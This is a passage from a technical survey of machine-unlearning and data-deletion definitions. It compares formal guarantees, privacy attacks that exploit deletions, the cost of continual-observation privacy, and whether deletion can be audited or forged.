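$$D_\lambda\big(\theta_i\,\|\,\pi(D')\big)\le\varepsilon_{dd}$$

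for every original dataset. The left side is the Rényi divergence of order λ, the same measure that gave the tighter group rule for Gaussian noise. It suits sequences of releases because further computation never increases it, and because the divergences of successive private releases add up. A limit on it also implies the one-sided (α, β) inequality, with π as the reference and

$$\alpha=\varepsilon_{dd}+\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\lambda-1}.$$

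With ε_dd = 0.1, λ = 25 and β = 10⁻⁶, α is about 0.68.

The procedure π may depend on the requester's rule but not on the deleted record. In the sum example, its output has to match a final sum of 2 or −2 without access to the record that determines which it is. The best π can do is output each value with probability 1/2, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. The definition therefore excludes this leak only if ε_dd is below 0.69.

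A company that always returns the same untrained model meets Chourasia and Shah's definition, as it does Sekhari and colleagues', so ensuring that a model is useful requires a separate limit on error. Chourasia and Shah think such a company should pass, because its model reveals nothing about anyone.

There is also a proven limit on what an attacker can learn about the deleted record. Whatever that record contained, the model is close to the same π, so the models for any two possible records are close to each other. An attacker's advantage, which is the probability of guessing "record A" when that is right minus the probability of guessing it when that is wrong, is at most √(2ε_dd). With ε_dd = 0.02 and two equally likely records, the attacker is right at most 60% of the time. At ε_dd = 0.5 the bound reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer limits the attacker.

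This limit is correct for a single model, but Chourasia and Shah state it for all later models together. They argue that the later models cannot add anything because the later data no longer contain the record. But the data may contain a copy of it, as in their median example.

Cohen and colleagues show that judging releases one at a time can miss a leak. Their algorithm first publishes a random string of bits. When someone deletes a record, it flips the bits wherever the record has a 1 and publishes the result. Each string on its own is random, but comparing the two reveals the record. Chourasia and Shah exclude comparisons with anything published before the deletion request, since they say the right to erasure does not cover those earlier releases.

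An unpublished variant gets around that exclusion. The company first publishes the raw data, then alternates between releasing a fresh random string and releasing the same string with its bits flipped according to Ben's record. If a requester copies Anna's record over Ben's before she leaves, comparing two releases made after she leaves reveals her record. Each release is random on its own, so ε_dd is zero. The new definition is therefore safe only if the early releases also reveal too little about Anna for anyone to copy her record.

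### What adaptive requests cost

Chourasia and Shah require their algorithm to train and delete in a way that is differentially private for the remaining records, so that changing one of them changes the output distribution by a Rényi divergence of at most ε_dp. Gupta and colleagues' theorem instead requires privacy for the training randomness.

Suppose the deletion procedure also achieves ε_dd for requests fixed in advance. Their theorem gives a total of

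$$\varepsilon_{dd}+p\,\varepsilon_{dp}$$

against a requester who has seen p releases. Together, those releases reveal at most pε_dp about Anna's record. The requests are computed from the releases, so they reveal no more than that. Once the requests are known, the procedure adds at most ε_dd.

The last of these steps has a gap, because the limit for fixed requests may fail for requests that depend on the training randomness. The following counterexample to the theorem is also not a published result. A company ignores its data and publishes a long random password. At each deletion, it publishes the result of a coin toss. The coin is fair unless the dataset contains records that equal the password. Each such record biases the coin one percentage point further towards the deleted value (0 or 1), up to 25 points.

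One record barely changes the coin, so each release is very private. Requests fixed in advance will almost never contain the password, so ε_dd is practically zero. But a requester who has seen the password can write it into 25 records, and the coin then shows the deleted value 75% of the time. The theorem would limit the attacker to about 52%, so it fails here. It does hold if the deletion procedure achieves ε_dd from every starting model, which is a much stricter condition.

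Chourasia and Shah also prove a partial converse, on which they base their claim that deletion requires privacy for the people who stay. Suppose one test can tell, with an advantage above δ, whether Anna's record was in the training data, and another can tell, with the same advantage, which of two neighbouring datasets the company used for a later model. A requester applies the first test to the first model and, depending on the result, overwrites everyone else's records with one of the two datasets. After Anna has left, the attacker applies the second test to the new model and so learns something about her.

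The two advantages multiply to more than δ², which has to stay within √(2ε_dd). No deletion guarantee against such requesters can therefore have an ε_dd below

$$\frac{\delta^4}{2}.$$

For δ = 0.9 this is about 0.33, which is a serious obstacle. For δ = 0.1 it is 0.00005, so the theorem barely constrains algorithms that leak only a little. The requester also has to replace every record except Anna's.

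### Noisy gradient descent

Chourasia and Shah propose an algorithm that follows the pattern of Descent-to-Delete but adds noise at every step of training and deletion. This noise keeps the remaining records private and helps erase the deleted one.

For smooth convex losses with bounded slope and a penalty on large parameters, private training already limits the deleted record's influence to ε_dp. Every further step without the record shrinks that influence by at least a fixed factor, so the number of steps needed for deletion is

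$$4\kappa\ln\frac{\varepsilon_{dp}}{\varepsilon_{dd}}.$$

Here κ is one plus the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to the penalty's strength. The number of records in the request doesn't appear, because the definition protects each deleted record separately rather than the group as a whole.

With a million records, 10,000 parameters, κ = 50, λ = 10, ε_dp = 1 and ε_dd = 0.01, training takes about 2,950 steps under Chourasia and Shah's theorem. Deletion takes about 920 steps. Keeping the model as accurate as a retrained one raises that to about 1,100 for any request of up to roughly 1,700 records, which is still only a little over a third of the steps needed to retrain. The expected excess error on the training data is of order λd/(ε_dp n²), or 10⁻⁷ here, which matches the best possible rate for private training. By Chourasia and Shah's comparison, their savings are of about the same order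 as those of Neel and colleagues' most efficient algorithm, but their method doesn't need the secret state that algorithm keeps.

These figures assume the requests were fixed in advance. If a requester has seen 100 releases, the total is 0.01 + 100 × 1, which guarantees nothing. To reduce the total to about 0.02, the company would need an ε_dp of about 0.0002. The error would then be of order 0.0005 with a million records, but 5 with 10,000 records, which is far too large for a useful model.

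In that situation, the extra steps hardly improve the guarantee. A private model left unchanged already achieves ε_dd = ε_dp for fixed requests, so its total after 100 releases is 101ε_dp. Perfect deletion would reduce that only to 100ε_dp. Chourasia and Shah say they do not want to replace deletion with private training, because deleted records should get stronger protection than remaining ones. But by their formula, deleted records get noticeably stronger protection only when requesters have seen very few releases or none.

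They also prove a version for non-convex losses, meant for neural networks. It requires a learning rate so small that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With the same numbers as before and a favourable value for the remaining constant, training would take more than ten trillion steps. They report no experiments.

### Deletion compliance

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) had already proposed a definition, deletion compliance, that does not mention retraining. Its principle is that a deleted record should leave no trace, and it applies to any service that collects data, not only to machine learning.

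The definition compares two runs. In the real run, Anna gives the company her data and later has it deleted. In the ideal run, she never contacts the company at all. Everybody else can deal with the company in both runs. Write m for the company's memory at the end and v for everything the other people have seen, with m₀ and v₀ for the same things in the ideal run. For every event E,

$$\big|\Pr[(m,v)\in E]-\Pr[(m_0,v_0)\in E]\big|\le\eta,$$

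where η must be negligibly small. For k people who act independently, η is at most k times its value for one.

The comparison includes the company's memory, so a company that keeps the secret count of deleted patients fails it. A company may keep anything between requests as long as the deleted record has left no trace in it. Such traces are easy to overlook, because many databases only mark a row as deleted or leave a gap where it was. Garg and colleagues therefore use storage whose layout depends only on its current contents, not on the earlier changes that produced them, a property called history independence.

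The requirement is much stricter if it also covers what other people have seen. The company cannot show Anna's data to anyone, even before she asks for deletion, because nobody would have seen it in the ideal run. It also needs a reliable way to check who is asking, or someone else could look up Anna's record by giving her name. A weaker version covers companies that pass data on to others, such as a storage service that rents its disks, if the recipients also delete properly when asked.

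Garg and colleagues do make an exception for some links between people's data. Suppose a company gives Anna a pseudonym computed from her name, she opens a second account under that pseudonym, and then she deletes only the first account. The second still contains information about her name, but the company has no way of knowing that. To exclude such cases, the definition requires that the person requesting deletion send messages only to the company, and that everything they sent be deleted.

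### Sums and bulletin boards

Cohen and colleagues object that both definitions, like differential privacy, rule out two simple services, reporting an exact sum and hosting a public bulletin board.

Deletion compliance rules out the board because other people can read Alice's post while it is up, which they could not have done if she had never posted. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* calls the definition "too restrictive" for this, since people post messages to have them read. Cohen and colleagues mention a weaker version from 2022 by Gao and colleagues, in which Alice contributes two records and deletes one, and others must not be able to tell which. This version lets others notice that a deletion took place, but it still rules out the sum and the board.

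A board can fail Chourasia and Shah's definition, even though the definition ignores what people saw before the deletion, because the guarantee must hold for every possible requester. Suppose a requester removes Bob's posts if Alice's post mentions him and Charlie's posts if it doesn't. After Alice's post is also deleted, the board still shows whether she mentioned Bob. The procedure π has no access to her post, so it cannot determine whose posts should be missing.

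Chourasia and Shah could answer that such services do expose deleted data, and that a definition should reflect this. Their position would be consistent, but a post that someone removes from an ordinary website would not count as deleted under their definition, however carefully the website erases it.

Cohen and colleagues also object that the definition does not directly limit what a deletion reveals about the people whose records remain, because the procedure π receives every record except the deleted one.

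### Whether deletion should undo other people's choices

In the sum example, the company erases the deleted number and recomputes the sum from the numbers that remain. Information about the deleted number still leaks because other people left in response to the first sum. One can accept that this leak is real and still doubt that a rule about deletion should make the company responsible for it.

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* turns this view into a definition called deletion-as-control. The company may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, its memory and behaviour must not depend on her data, except through the effects it has already had on other people. For example, if Bob has copied Alice's post and published it under his own name, his copy stays.

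The definition tests this by replaying the messages that everyone except Alice sent to the company in the real run. The company's memory after the real deletion must be one that the replay could also have produced, with random choices that are about as likely as ordinary ones. In the first row of the sum example, the replay contains the numbers −2 and 2 and the request to delete −2. It ends with 2, as the real run did, so the company passes. The median example passes in the same way, because the copies of Anna's age came from somebody else. A company that secretly keeps Anna's own deleted value fails.

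Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, also separate deletion from secrecy. Their definition requires the company's memory to contain nothing about the deleted record beyond what other people have already seen. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* considers this too weak, because a bulletin board that records who has read each post could keep any post that somebody has read, even after the post's author asks for its deletion.

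It makes little difference to Anna whether someone learns her age from what the company kept or from copies that others made, and a company that publishes exact medians makes such copying easy. This is the best reason to want the protection Chourasia and Shah describe. But the company usually cannot tell which of the remaining records are reactions to hers. Even if it could, it would have to alter Bob's data or ignore his request to leave, and he has the same rights as she does. The company can instead reveal less in what it publishes, a duty that begins long before anyone asks for deletion.

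Article 17 of Europe's GDPR covers one version of this problem. Garg and colleagues quote it as requiring a company that has made personal data public and must erase them to take "reasonable steps" to inform others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too. The article does not require the company to undo everything that other people did after seeing the data.

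## The case for protecting the people who stay

Chourasia and Shah want deletion to protect the person who leaves, while Cohen and colleagues worry about everybody else. They argue that someone who controls a few records can learn about other people's records by having those few deleted one after another, and that no definition satisfied by full retraining rules this out. Full retraining satisfies every version of the (α, β) guarantee. It also satisfies deletion-as-control and Godin and Lamontagne's definition, because a company that recomputes everything from the remaining data keeps no trace of a deleted record.

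### Comparing a model before and after

As the hospital's exact average showed, the guarantee doesn't limit what the releases before and after a deletion reveal together. If an exact total of patient visits drops from 212 to 205 when Anna's record is deleted, anyone who sees both totals can subtract to find that she made 7 visits.

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of how well this attack works on trained models. They deleted one record, retrained from scratch and let an attacker query both the original and the retrained model. The attacker, who had practised on similar models, had to tell deleted records from records the company had never used. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above an unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

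| Data and model | AUC from the original model alone | AUC from both models |
|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

An attacker could learn almost nothing about who was in the training data from the logistic regression or the decision tree alone. Asking for deletion exposed the people in those datasets. The attack worked less well when the company deleted many records at once, and it did about as well as guessing when the company published only predicted labels.

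Chen and colleagues also tried the attack on the records that stayed. After one deletion, its AUC was higher than that of an attack on the original model but still below 0.6. Later experiments deleted more records. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker 5% of the training images to delete and tested whether the attacker could tell the remaining images from unseen ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network, the attacker was right 84% of the time using the original model, 86% using the retrained one and 94% using both. Retraining hardly changed the predictions on memorized images but shifted those on unseen images.

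Much of that leak existed before any deletion, since the network classified all its training images correctly but only 81% of new ones. Two models trained on the same data would also differ more on unseen images than on memorized ones, so part of the gain may come just from having a second model. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's success rate to between 51% and 53%, but it lowered accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points across the four combinations of data and network.

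Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found that an existing attack identified 80% of the CIFAR-10 images that were not deleted as training data before a deletion, and 91% after retraining. Those figures don't include the rate at which the attack wrongly flagged unseen images, which may also have risen.

### When one deletion exposes somebody else

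A median gives a simple example of how deleting one person's record can harm others. Suppose five patients are aged 30, 41, 52, 60 and 75, and the hospital publishes the median, 52. Alice, who is 60, then has her record deleted. Four ages remain, and the hospital's rule for even numbers is to publish the lower of the two middle values, so it now publishes 41, which is the age of another patient who didn't request a deletion.

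Something similar can happen with k-means clustering. Suppose an algorithm has sorted six values into {1, 2, 6} and {8, 9, 13}, with centres 3 and 10. The attacker owns the 13 and deletes it. The right-hand centre moves to 8.5, which is closer to 6 than the left-hand centre is, so 6 changes groups and the left-hand centre moves to 1.5. If the attacker knows that the left-hand group shrank from three values to two, they can calculate the value that left: 3 × 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 6. Cohen and colleagues simulated this attack on values drawn from several distributions, and it exposed other people's values several times in a run. The attacker didn't need to be told the group sizes, because they could usually work them out from the fact that sizes are whole numbers.

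In the published version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with first observing, in 2022, that deletions can harm the people who remain. Carlini and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to a membership attack and found that other records, which had been safe, became vulnerable. They called this the privacy onion effect.

Cohen and colleagues raise an objection to their own median example. An exact median always publishes somebody's age, with or without deletions. A rule could also publish nothing while the dataset has at least n records and everything once it has fewer. A deletion would then trigger the leak, but the flaw would be in the rule. They therefore look for a task that a company can perform privately on a fixed dataset, but that no algorithm can perform safely once people may delete their records.

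### The counting attack

In the example, each record names an item, and the company publishes the number of items whose record count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the count for only one item, so it changes the published number by at most 1. Noise of about 1/ε is therefore enough to make a single release private.

This example uses four items. The hidden dataset, which belongs to other people, contains one copy each of items 1 and 3. The attacker owns 12 copies of every item and wants to know how many of items 1 and 2 are in the hidden dataset. They delete two of their own copies of each of those items, then read the published count.

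| Item | Hidden copies | Total at the start | Total after the deletions | Remainder | Total after one more deletion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Only item 1 has a remainder of 2, so the count is 1, which is correct. The attacker's remaining 10 copies of a chosen item leave a remainder of 1, and a hidden copy raises that to 2. Items the attacker left alone have a remainder of 0 or 1, so they are never counted.

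The attacker then deletes one more copy each of items 1 and 2. This leaves 9 of their own copies of each, again a multiple of 3, and they can ask about another set. Each question uses three copies of each chosen item, so 12 copies last for four questions. In general, 3n copies of each of n items are enough for n questions.

### Rebuilding the dataset from the answers

The attacker could ask about each item separately if the answers were exact, but each true answer would be 0 or 1, so noise of 10 would hide it. Cohen and colleagues instead use a set of n overlapping questions that Dwork and Yekhanin published in 2008.

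For four items, questions of this kind are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The true answers are 2, 2, 1 and 1. To test item 3, the attacker adds the answers to the questions that include it and subtracts the others, which gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. The other items cancel out because each appears in as many added questions as subtracted ones. The same calculation gives 0 for items 2 and 4. Item 1 is in all four questions, so the attacker has to find it by elimination. There are two hidden records and one is item 3, so the other must be item 1.

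With n items, the calculation gives n/2 for an item that is in the hidden set and 0 for one that isn't. If each answer has independent noise of typical size e, the noise in the total is only about e√n. The noise can therefore conceal the set only if e is comparable to √n. For a million items, that means errors in the hundreds, whereas a single private release with ε = 0.1 needs noise of about 10. Dwork and Yekhanin's result also covers errors that are not random, provided their average square is far below n.

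This attack is powerful but expensive. The attacker has to own 3n² records to expose n/2, which for a million items is three trillion.

### Fewer controlled records

A different task makes the attack much easier. The task now includes the n questions, and the dataset contains blank records as well as ordinary ones. The number of blanks determines which batch of t questions the company has to answer about the ordinary records, and a tolerance k lets the company count the blanks with some noise. The attacker owns the blanks, and each time they delete 3k of them, the company has to answer the next batch. After n/t batches, the attacker has all n answers.

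Larger batches need fewer deletions, but answering more questions privately at once takes more noise. The noise stays well below √n as long as t is a small enough fraction of n. Each release is then private and accurate, but the attacker can combine all the releases to rebuild almost the whole dataset. The attacker needs 3kn/t records, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows without limit (ω(1)).

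That version of the theorem uses a δ that shrinks only slowly, which is much weaker than the usual requirement. A conventional δ raises the number of records the attacker needs, but the increase doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose there are a billion items, half of them in the hidden set, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹². The formulas in the proof imply that an attacker who controls about 2.4 million records could classify at least 90% of the items correctly. With a trillion items and the same ε and δ, 2.4 million records would still be enough.

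The theorem applies to any algorithm that stays accurate on the remaining data, and the (α, β) guarantee helps ensure that accuracy. If a retrained model's answer would be badly wrong with probability one in a million, the answer after deletion is badly wrong with probability at most e^α in a million, plus β. The guarantee therefore also helps keep the attacker's information accurate.

The theorem shows what the definitions allow, not what a typical model leaks, because nobody would want to perform this task in practice. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that existing unlearning algorithms are not necessarily bad and that some meet the stricter standard they propose. The attack can also work by adding records. In the counting task, someone could get the same answers by adding one copy of each chosen item and then two more. But a company can usually decline new records, whereas the law may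 require it to honour a deletion request.

### What it costs to protect every release

Each release in these attacks can be differentially private on its own, but the privacy losses add up, and if the company draws fresh noise every time, the attacker can average much of it away. To stop the attack with differential privacy, the company has to make the whole series of releases private together. Dwork and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2010 as privacy under continual observation.

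Protecting a running count adds a moderate amount of error. The standard method divides the timeline into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and draws one noise value for each block. Each release includes the noise from the blocks that make up the time so far, at most 21 values for a million releases. Neighbouring releases share much of their noise, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Kaplan and colleagues put the unavoidable error at order (log T)^1.5 for T releases, or about 50 for a million if the unknown constant is 1. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to having to answer before the later data arrive.

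Other statistics require far larger errors. In *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2021) consider a health agency that tracks many conditions and repeatedly publishes the number of cases of the most common one. For a single release, an error of about 1/ε is enough. For T releases, they prove that the error has to be roughly T^(1/3) times larger if there are enough conditions. With ε = 1, a million releases and at least 10,000 conditions, the error is of order 100 instead of 1. The counting attack is a variant of one that Jain and colleagues used to show that the error must be large. Cohen and colleagues point out whose records are exposed when it isn't.

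A company can avoid the attack by training with enough privacy for the whole group of deleted records and then leaving the model alone, because it publishes nothing new to compare. But the model then no longer reflects changes in the data. In the four-item example, the published count would never change, so it would soon be wrong for the records that remain.

### Nothing beyond the first release

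Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that concerns only the people who stay. Write z₀ for the first release, y₁, …, y_j for the deleted records in order, and z₁, …, z_j for the releases that follow the deletions. An algorithm is k-undeleted-safe if there is a procedure Sim, called a simulator, such that

$$\mathrm{Sim}(z_0, y_1, \dots, y_j)\;\approx\;(z_0, z_1, \dots, z_j)$$

for every dataset and every list of at most k deletions. The sign ≈ means that the two sides have nearly the same distribution, and one way to measure this is the inequality from differential privacy.

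The simulator is not given the remaining records. If it can still produce a convincing copy of everything the company published, the attacker could have produced one too, from the first release and the deleted values. The attacker therefore learned nothing new from the later releases about anyone who stayed.

The exact median fails this test. If we replace the patient aged 41 with one aged 45, the first median is still 52 and Alice is still 60, so the simulator receives the same input. But the next release is 41 in one case and 45 in the other, and no simulator can match both.

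This simplest version assumes that the attacker fixes the list of deletions in advance. A stricter one lets them choose the order of deletions as they go, among records they already control. The strictest also lets them take over more records along the way, up to k in total. Another variant gives the simulator extra information about the dataset, so that a company whose task fails the test can state exactly how much more it leaks. The published paper adds that an attacker could start watching late, and the first release they see would then replace z₀.

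### What the definition permits

An algorithm passes even the strictest version of the guarantee if the first release and the deleted values fully determine everything it publishes later. An algorithm that publishes an exact sum meets this condition because each new sum is the old one minus the deleted value. A bulletin board also meets it because a deletion just removes the post. Deletion compliance and the definition of Chourasia and Shah rule out both algorithms.

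The first release can also be private. Suppose 40 patients in a hospital have a disease, and the hospital publishes a noisy count of 43. When Anna, one of the 40, leaves, the hospital subtracts 1 and publishes 42. Anyone who compares the two counts learns that Anna had the disease, but they learn nothing new about Ben, who stays, because the noise is still +3. The error also stays the same however many people leave, whereas protecting the leavers as well would make it grow with the number of deletions.

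This method also agrees with retraining if requests don't depend on the published count. In that case, 42 has the same distribution as a fresh noisy count of the remaining patients, so α = β = 0. Otherwise the guarantee can fail, as it does for other methods that reuse old noise.

Cohen and colleagues generalize the example into a method. The company finds a set of totals from which it can compute the result it wants, publishes them once with noise, and subtracts each deleted record's contribution. For an approximate median, the totals are the numbers of people in different age ranges. For machine learning, Cohen and colleagues cite the models that Cao and Yang studied in 2015, which depend on the data only through sums over the records. The noise stays small only if there are few such sums and the company can fix them in advance. The sums for a neural network can't be fixed in advance, because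 what each training step computes from the data depends on the steps before it, so the method doesn't apply to the networks in the membership experiments.

### What it does not promise the person who leaves

The simulator receives the deleted records, so a company may reveal them completely and still satisfy the definition. It could answer Anna's deletion request by publishing her whole file. It could also ignore the request and repeat the first release forever, because the definition doesn't require later releases to reflect deletions. The definition also doesn't limit the first release, so a company that begins by publishing the entire dataset passes, because later releases have nothing left to expose.

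These omissions are deliberate. Cohen and colleagues treat the choice of what to publish at the start as a separate decision, and they think Alice should be free to delete her data even if the deletion exposes her, as long as she knows the risk. That view is reasonable for someone who wants control over her data and doesn't mind who knows about it, but much less so for a patient who leaves to keep her diagnosis secret. Few people who ask for deletion will know that the request itself can reveal their record. The protection for those who stay also ends when they leave, so Ben is protected when Anna deletes her data, but deleting his own could expose him.

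The definition therefore needs a second one to ensure that deletion happens at all. Kaplan and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, combine the two aims and also protect people who leave. They require the whole series of releases to be differentially private, so that adding or removing any single update, whether an arrival or a deletion, hardly changes the distribution of the series. Someone who joins and later leaves accounts for two updates, and so gets the weaker protection that differential privacy gives a group of two. Their other requirement, which they call retroactivity, is that if two different histories lead to the same surviving data from some point on, all releases from then on have the same joint distribution. This is stricter than matching retraining one release at a time, because it also covers what later releases reveal in combination.

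For sums and for some existing clustering algorithms, retroactivity adds no error beyond what privacy already adds. The block method for running counts is already retroactive, since its noise doesn't depend on the data. Counting distinct values is harder. Existing private algorithms add little noise when values rarely appear or disappear, but they have to keep a record of past activity, including that of people who have since left. A retroactive algorithm has to forget those people's activity. Kaplan and colleagues prove that its error must be of order T^(1/4) even if nobody ever leaves, whereas the error of the best earlier algorithm grows only like (log T)³ in that case. With all constants set to one, the retroactive algorithm's error exceeds the earlier one's only beyond about 10²⁰ releases, so the gap matters more for the theory than for any real service. Kaplan and colleagues leave open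 whether there is a task for which retroactivity makes the worst-case error larger.

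## Where the positions disagree, and what can be tested

The rival definitions differ in which distribution they use as the reference, whether deletion requests may depend on published results, whether the guarantee covers one release or all of them, and whose privacy it protects. They rarely contradict each other mathematically. Each difference involves both a value judgement and questions that a proof or measurement could answer.

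### What is a choice and what is not

The usual reference, retraining on the remaining data, treats everyone who has left as one group. Benarroch and colleagues use a separate reference for each request. The usual reference gives the first person to leave a better guarantee than the hundredth, and whether that is unfair is a value judgement. Tests can measure how much computing time each reference requires and how much accuracy is lost by using it.

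Chourasia and Shah use a procedure that never saw the deleted record as their reference. This choice creates a disagreement only when requests depend on releases. They point out that if requests are fixed in advance, retraining is itself such a procedure. A method without secret state that comes close to retraining then passes their test too, apart from differences in how the two definitions measure closeness.

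A company could test whether users' deletion requests depend on the model they see by showing slightly different models to random groups of users and comparing their requests. The papers discussed so far either simulate requests that depend on the model or assume there are none. It is a value judgement whether a guarantee should also hold against someone who chooses which records to delete by hashing the model's parameters, which few real users would do.

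Proofs have settled much of the dispute about single releases by showing that a guarantee for each release separately does not limit what several releases reveal together. The open question is which releases an observer can compare. Benarroch and colleagues assume that the company withdraws each old model, while Chourasia and Shah leave out anything published before the deletion request. Whether a company has withdrawn its old models is a factual question, but deciding if earlier releases should count requires legal and moral judgement.

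The disagreement over whose privacy counts is mostly about values. Cohen and colleagues justify setting aside what the first release reveals by analogy with secure computation in cryptography, where several parties calculate a result together and the protocol guarantees only that nothing leaks beyond that result. Their counting attack shows that for some tasks, no accurate method can protect the people whose data stays in. How much an ordinary model leaks about those people has to be measured.

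### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to four simple systems. "Close to retraining" refers to the (α, β) guarantee, or its (α, β, γ) version if requests are adaptive. "Record-independent" refers to Chourasia and Shah's definition, and the last column uses Cohen and colleagues' definition.

| System | Close to retraining, fixed requests | Close to retraining, adaptive requests | Record-independent, adaptive requests | Protects those who stay |
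|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum, recomputed after each deletion | Yes, α = 0 | Yes, α = 0 | No | Yes |
| Privately trained model, left unchanged | Yes, α = kε for k records | Only with a very large α | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining with fresh randomness | Yes, α = 0 | Yes, α = 0 | Only if training is private | Not in general |
| SISA | Yes, α = 0 | No | No | Not in general |

The exact sum matches retraining whatever people request, because it is deterministic. It also protects those who stay, since anyone can work out the new sum from the old one and the deleted value. It fails record-independence, sometimes severely, because other people's reactions can preserve what the deleted record contained. Suppose Anna's record could hold any of 1,000 values, and a requester who knows the other records writes her value into Ben's record before she leaves. The final sum then has 1,000 possible values,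 and any single distribution has a divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from at least one of them.

The unchanged private model, by contrast, fails closeness to retraining under adaptive requests, because a request can carry information about the old training randomness, as in the hashing example. It passes record-independence because private training without Anna's record gives nearly the same distribution of models, and no later request can alter the published model. The divergence therefore stays at ε_dp no matter how many releases people have seen, although Chourasia and Shah's general theorem would allow it to grow with each release. The model also protects people whose records remain, because later releases only repeat the first.

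Full retraining is the reference, so it meets the criteria in the first two columns by definition. It fails record-independence if the models reveal enough about a record for somebody to copy it. Private training limits how much they reveal, but its guarantee weakens as requesters see more releases. Retraining may also expose people who stay, as the exact median does.

SISA passes the first column if the company assigns each record to a shard independently. It fails the second because requesters can learn how the records were split, and the third because it stores the old models and the split, while the definition forbids secret state. Publishing the old models and the split would not help, since people could still copy what the models reveal. SISA also doesn't reliably protect people whose records remain, because retraining a shard can expose a remaining record just as full retraining can.

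An algorithm that always publishes the same constant passes all four columns, so the definitions are compatible. Passing all four is harder for a useful algorithm, such as one that publishes how many of a hospital's patients have a disease. Publishing the exact count fails record-independence, and repeating one noisy count forever fails closeness to retraining under adaptive requests. Adding fresh noise to every release fails the last column, because averaging the releases reveals more about the remaining patients than the first release did.

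The hospital could also subtract each departing patient's contribution from the first noisy count, which protects those who stay. But suppose the noisy count is a whole number, and a requester removes another sick patient whenever the count is odd. The count is then even when Anna leaves, so the next count is odd if and only if she had the disease. These conclusions follow from the definitions and are not published results.

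### Estimating α by attack

A company may also claim a guarantee that its method doesn't have. Suppose a test raises the alarm for a fraction t of unlearned models and a fraction f of retrained ones. The guarantee limits t to e^α f + β, so

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\ln\frac{t-\beta}{f}.$$

If a test detects half of the unlearned models and wrongly flags 1% of the retrained ones, then α must be at least 3.9 for β = 0.001, so a company's claim of α = 1 with the same β is false.

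The false-alarm rate f limits how large an α a test can demonstrate. Even a test that detects every unlearned model can demonstrate an α above 10 only if f is below about 1 in 22,000, and the auditor needs enough retrained models to establish such a low rate. If none of N retrained models sets off a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7/N. The table shows the largest α that an auditor can demonstrate with 95% confidence if the test never makes a mistake and β = 0.

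| Unlearned models, and the same number of retrained ones | Largest α the test can demonstrate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Using ten times as many models raises the bound by only 2.3, so demonstrating an α of 20 would take about 1.8 billion models of each kind.

Many papers skip this calculation and report only how accurately an attack identifies deleted records. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) explain in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* why this is unreliable. The result depends on the attack and on which records the researchers use, and full retraining doesn't always get the best score, even though it is the standard. An attack may label some records as training data only because they are easy to classify.

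They therefore split the data at random into records to keep, records to delete and an equal number of unused records, and measure the attack's advantage over all such splits. Retraining uses neither the deleted nor the unused records, so swapping the two sets does not change the retrained model. Any bias in the attack cancels out, and its advantage against retraining is exactly zero.

### Why the model alone proves nothing

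Someone with only the company's published model can't use the estimate, because t and f describe many runs of training and deletion. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither a model nor even a complete log of its training can prove a deletion, because different datasets can produce the same model.

Each training step usually averages the adjustments from a batch of records, and a different batch can give almost the same average. Suppose a company logs the parameters and the batch at every step, and an inspector reruns the steps to check that the results agree within a small tolerance. After Anna asks for deletion, the company could leave the model unchanged and replace every logged batch that contained her record with one that didn't but gives almost the same average. This substitution, which Thudi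 and colleagues call forging, would make the log consistent with a plausible training run without her.

They tested forging on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For each step that used a given image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step ended about 0.000001 away from the original parameters. When they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 0.0001. They also prove that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow.

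These errors are less striking than they look, because leaving one image out of a batch of 1,000 would also hardly change the step. At the learning rate used, each image moves the parameters by only 0.00001 times the size of its gradient. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) disputes that forging is easy in practice. It cites earlier work in which forged batches typically caused larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training, so a strict inspector could notice them. It also proves, under a condition on the data, that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless somebody has engineered the data.

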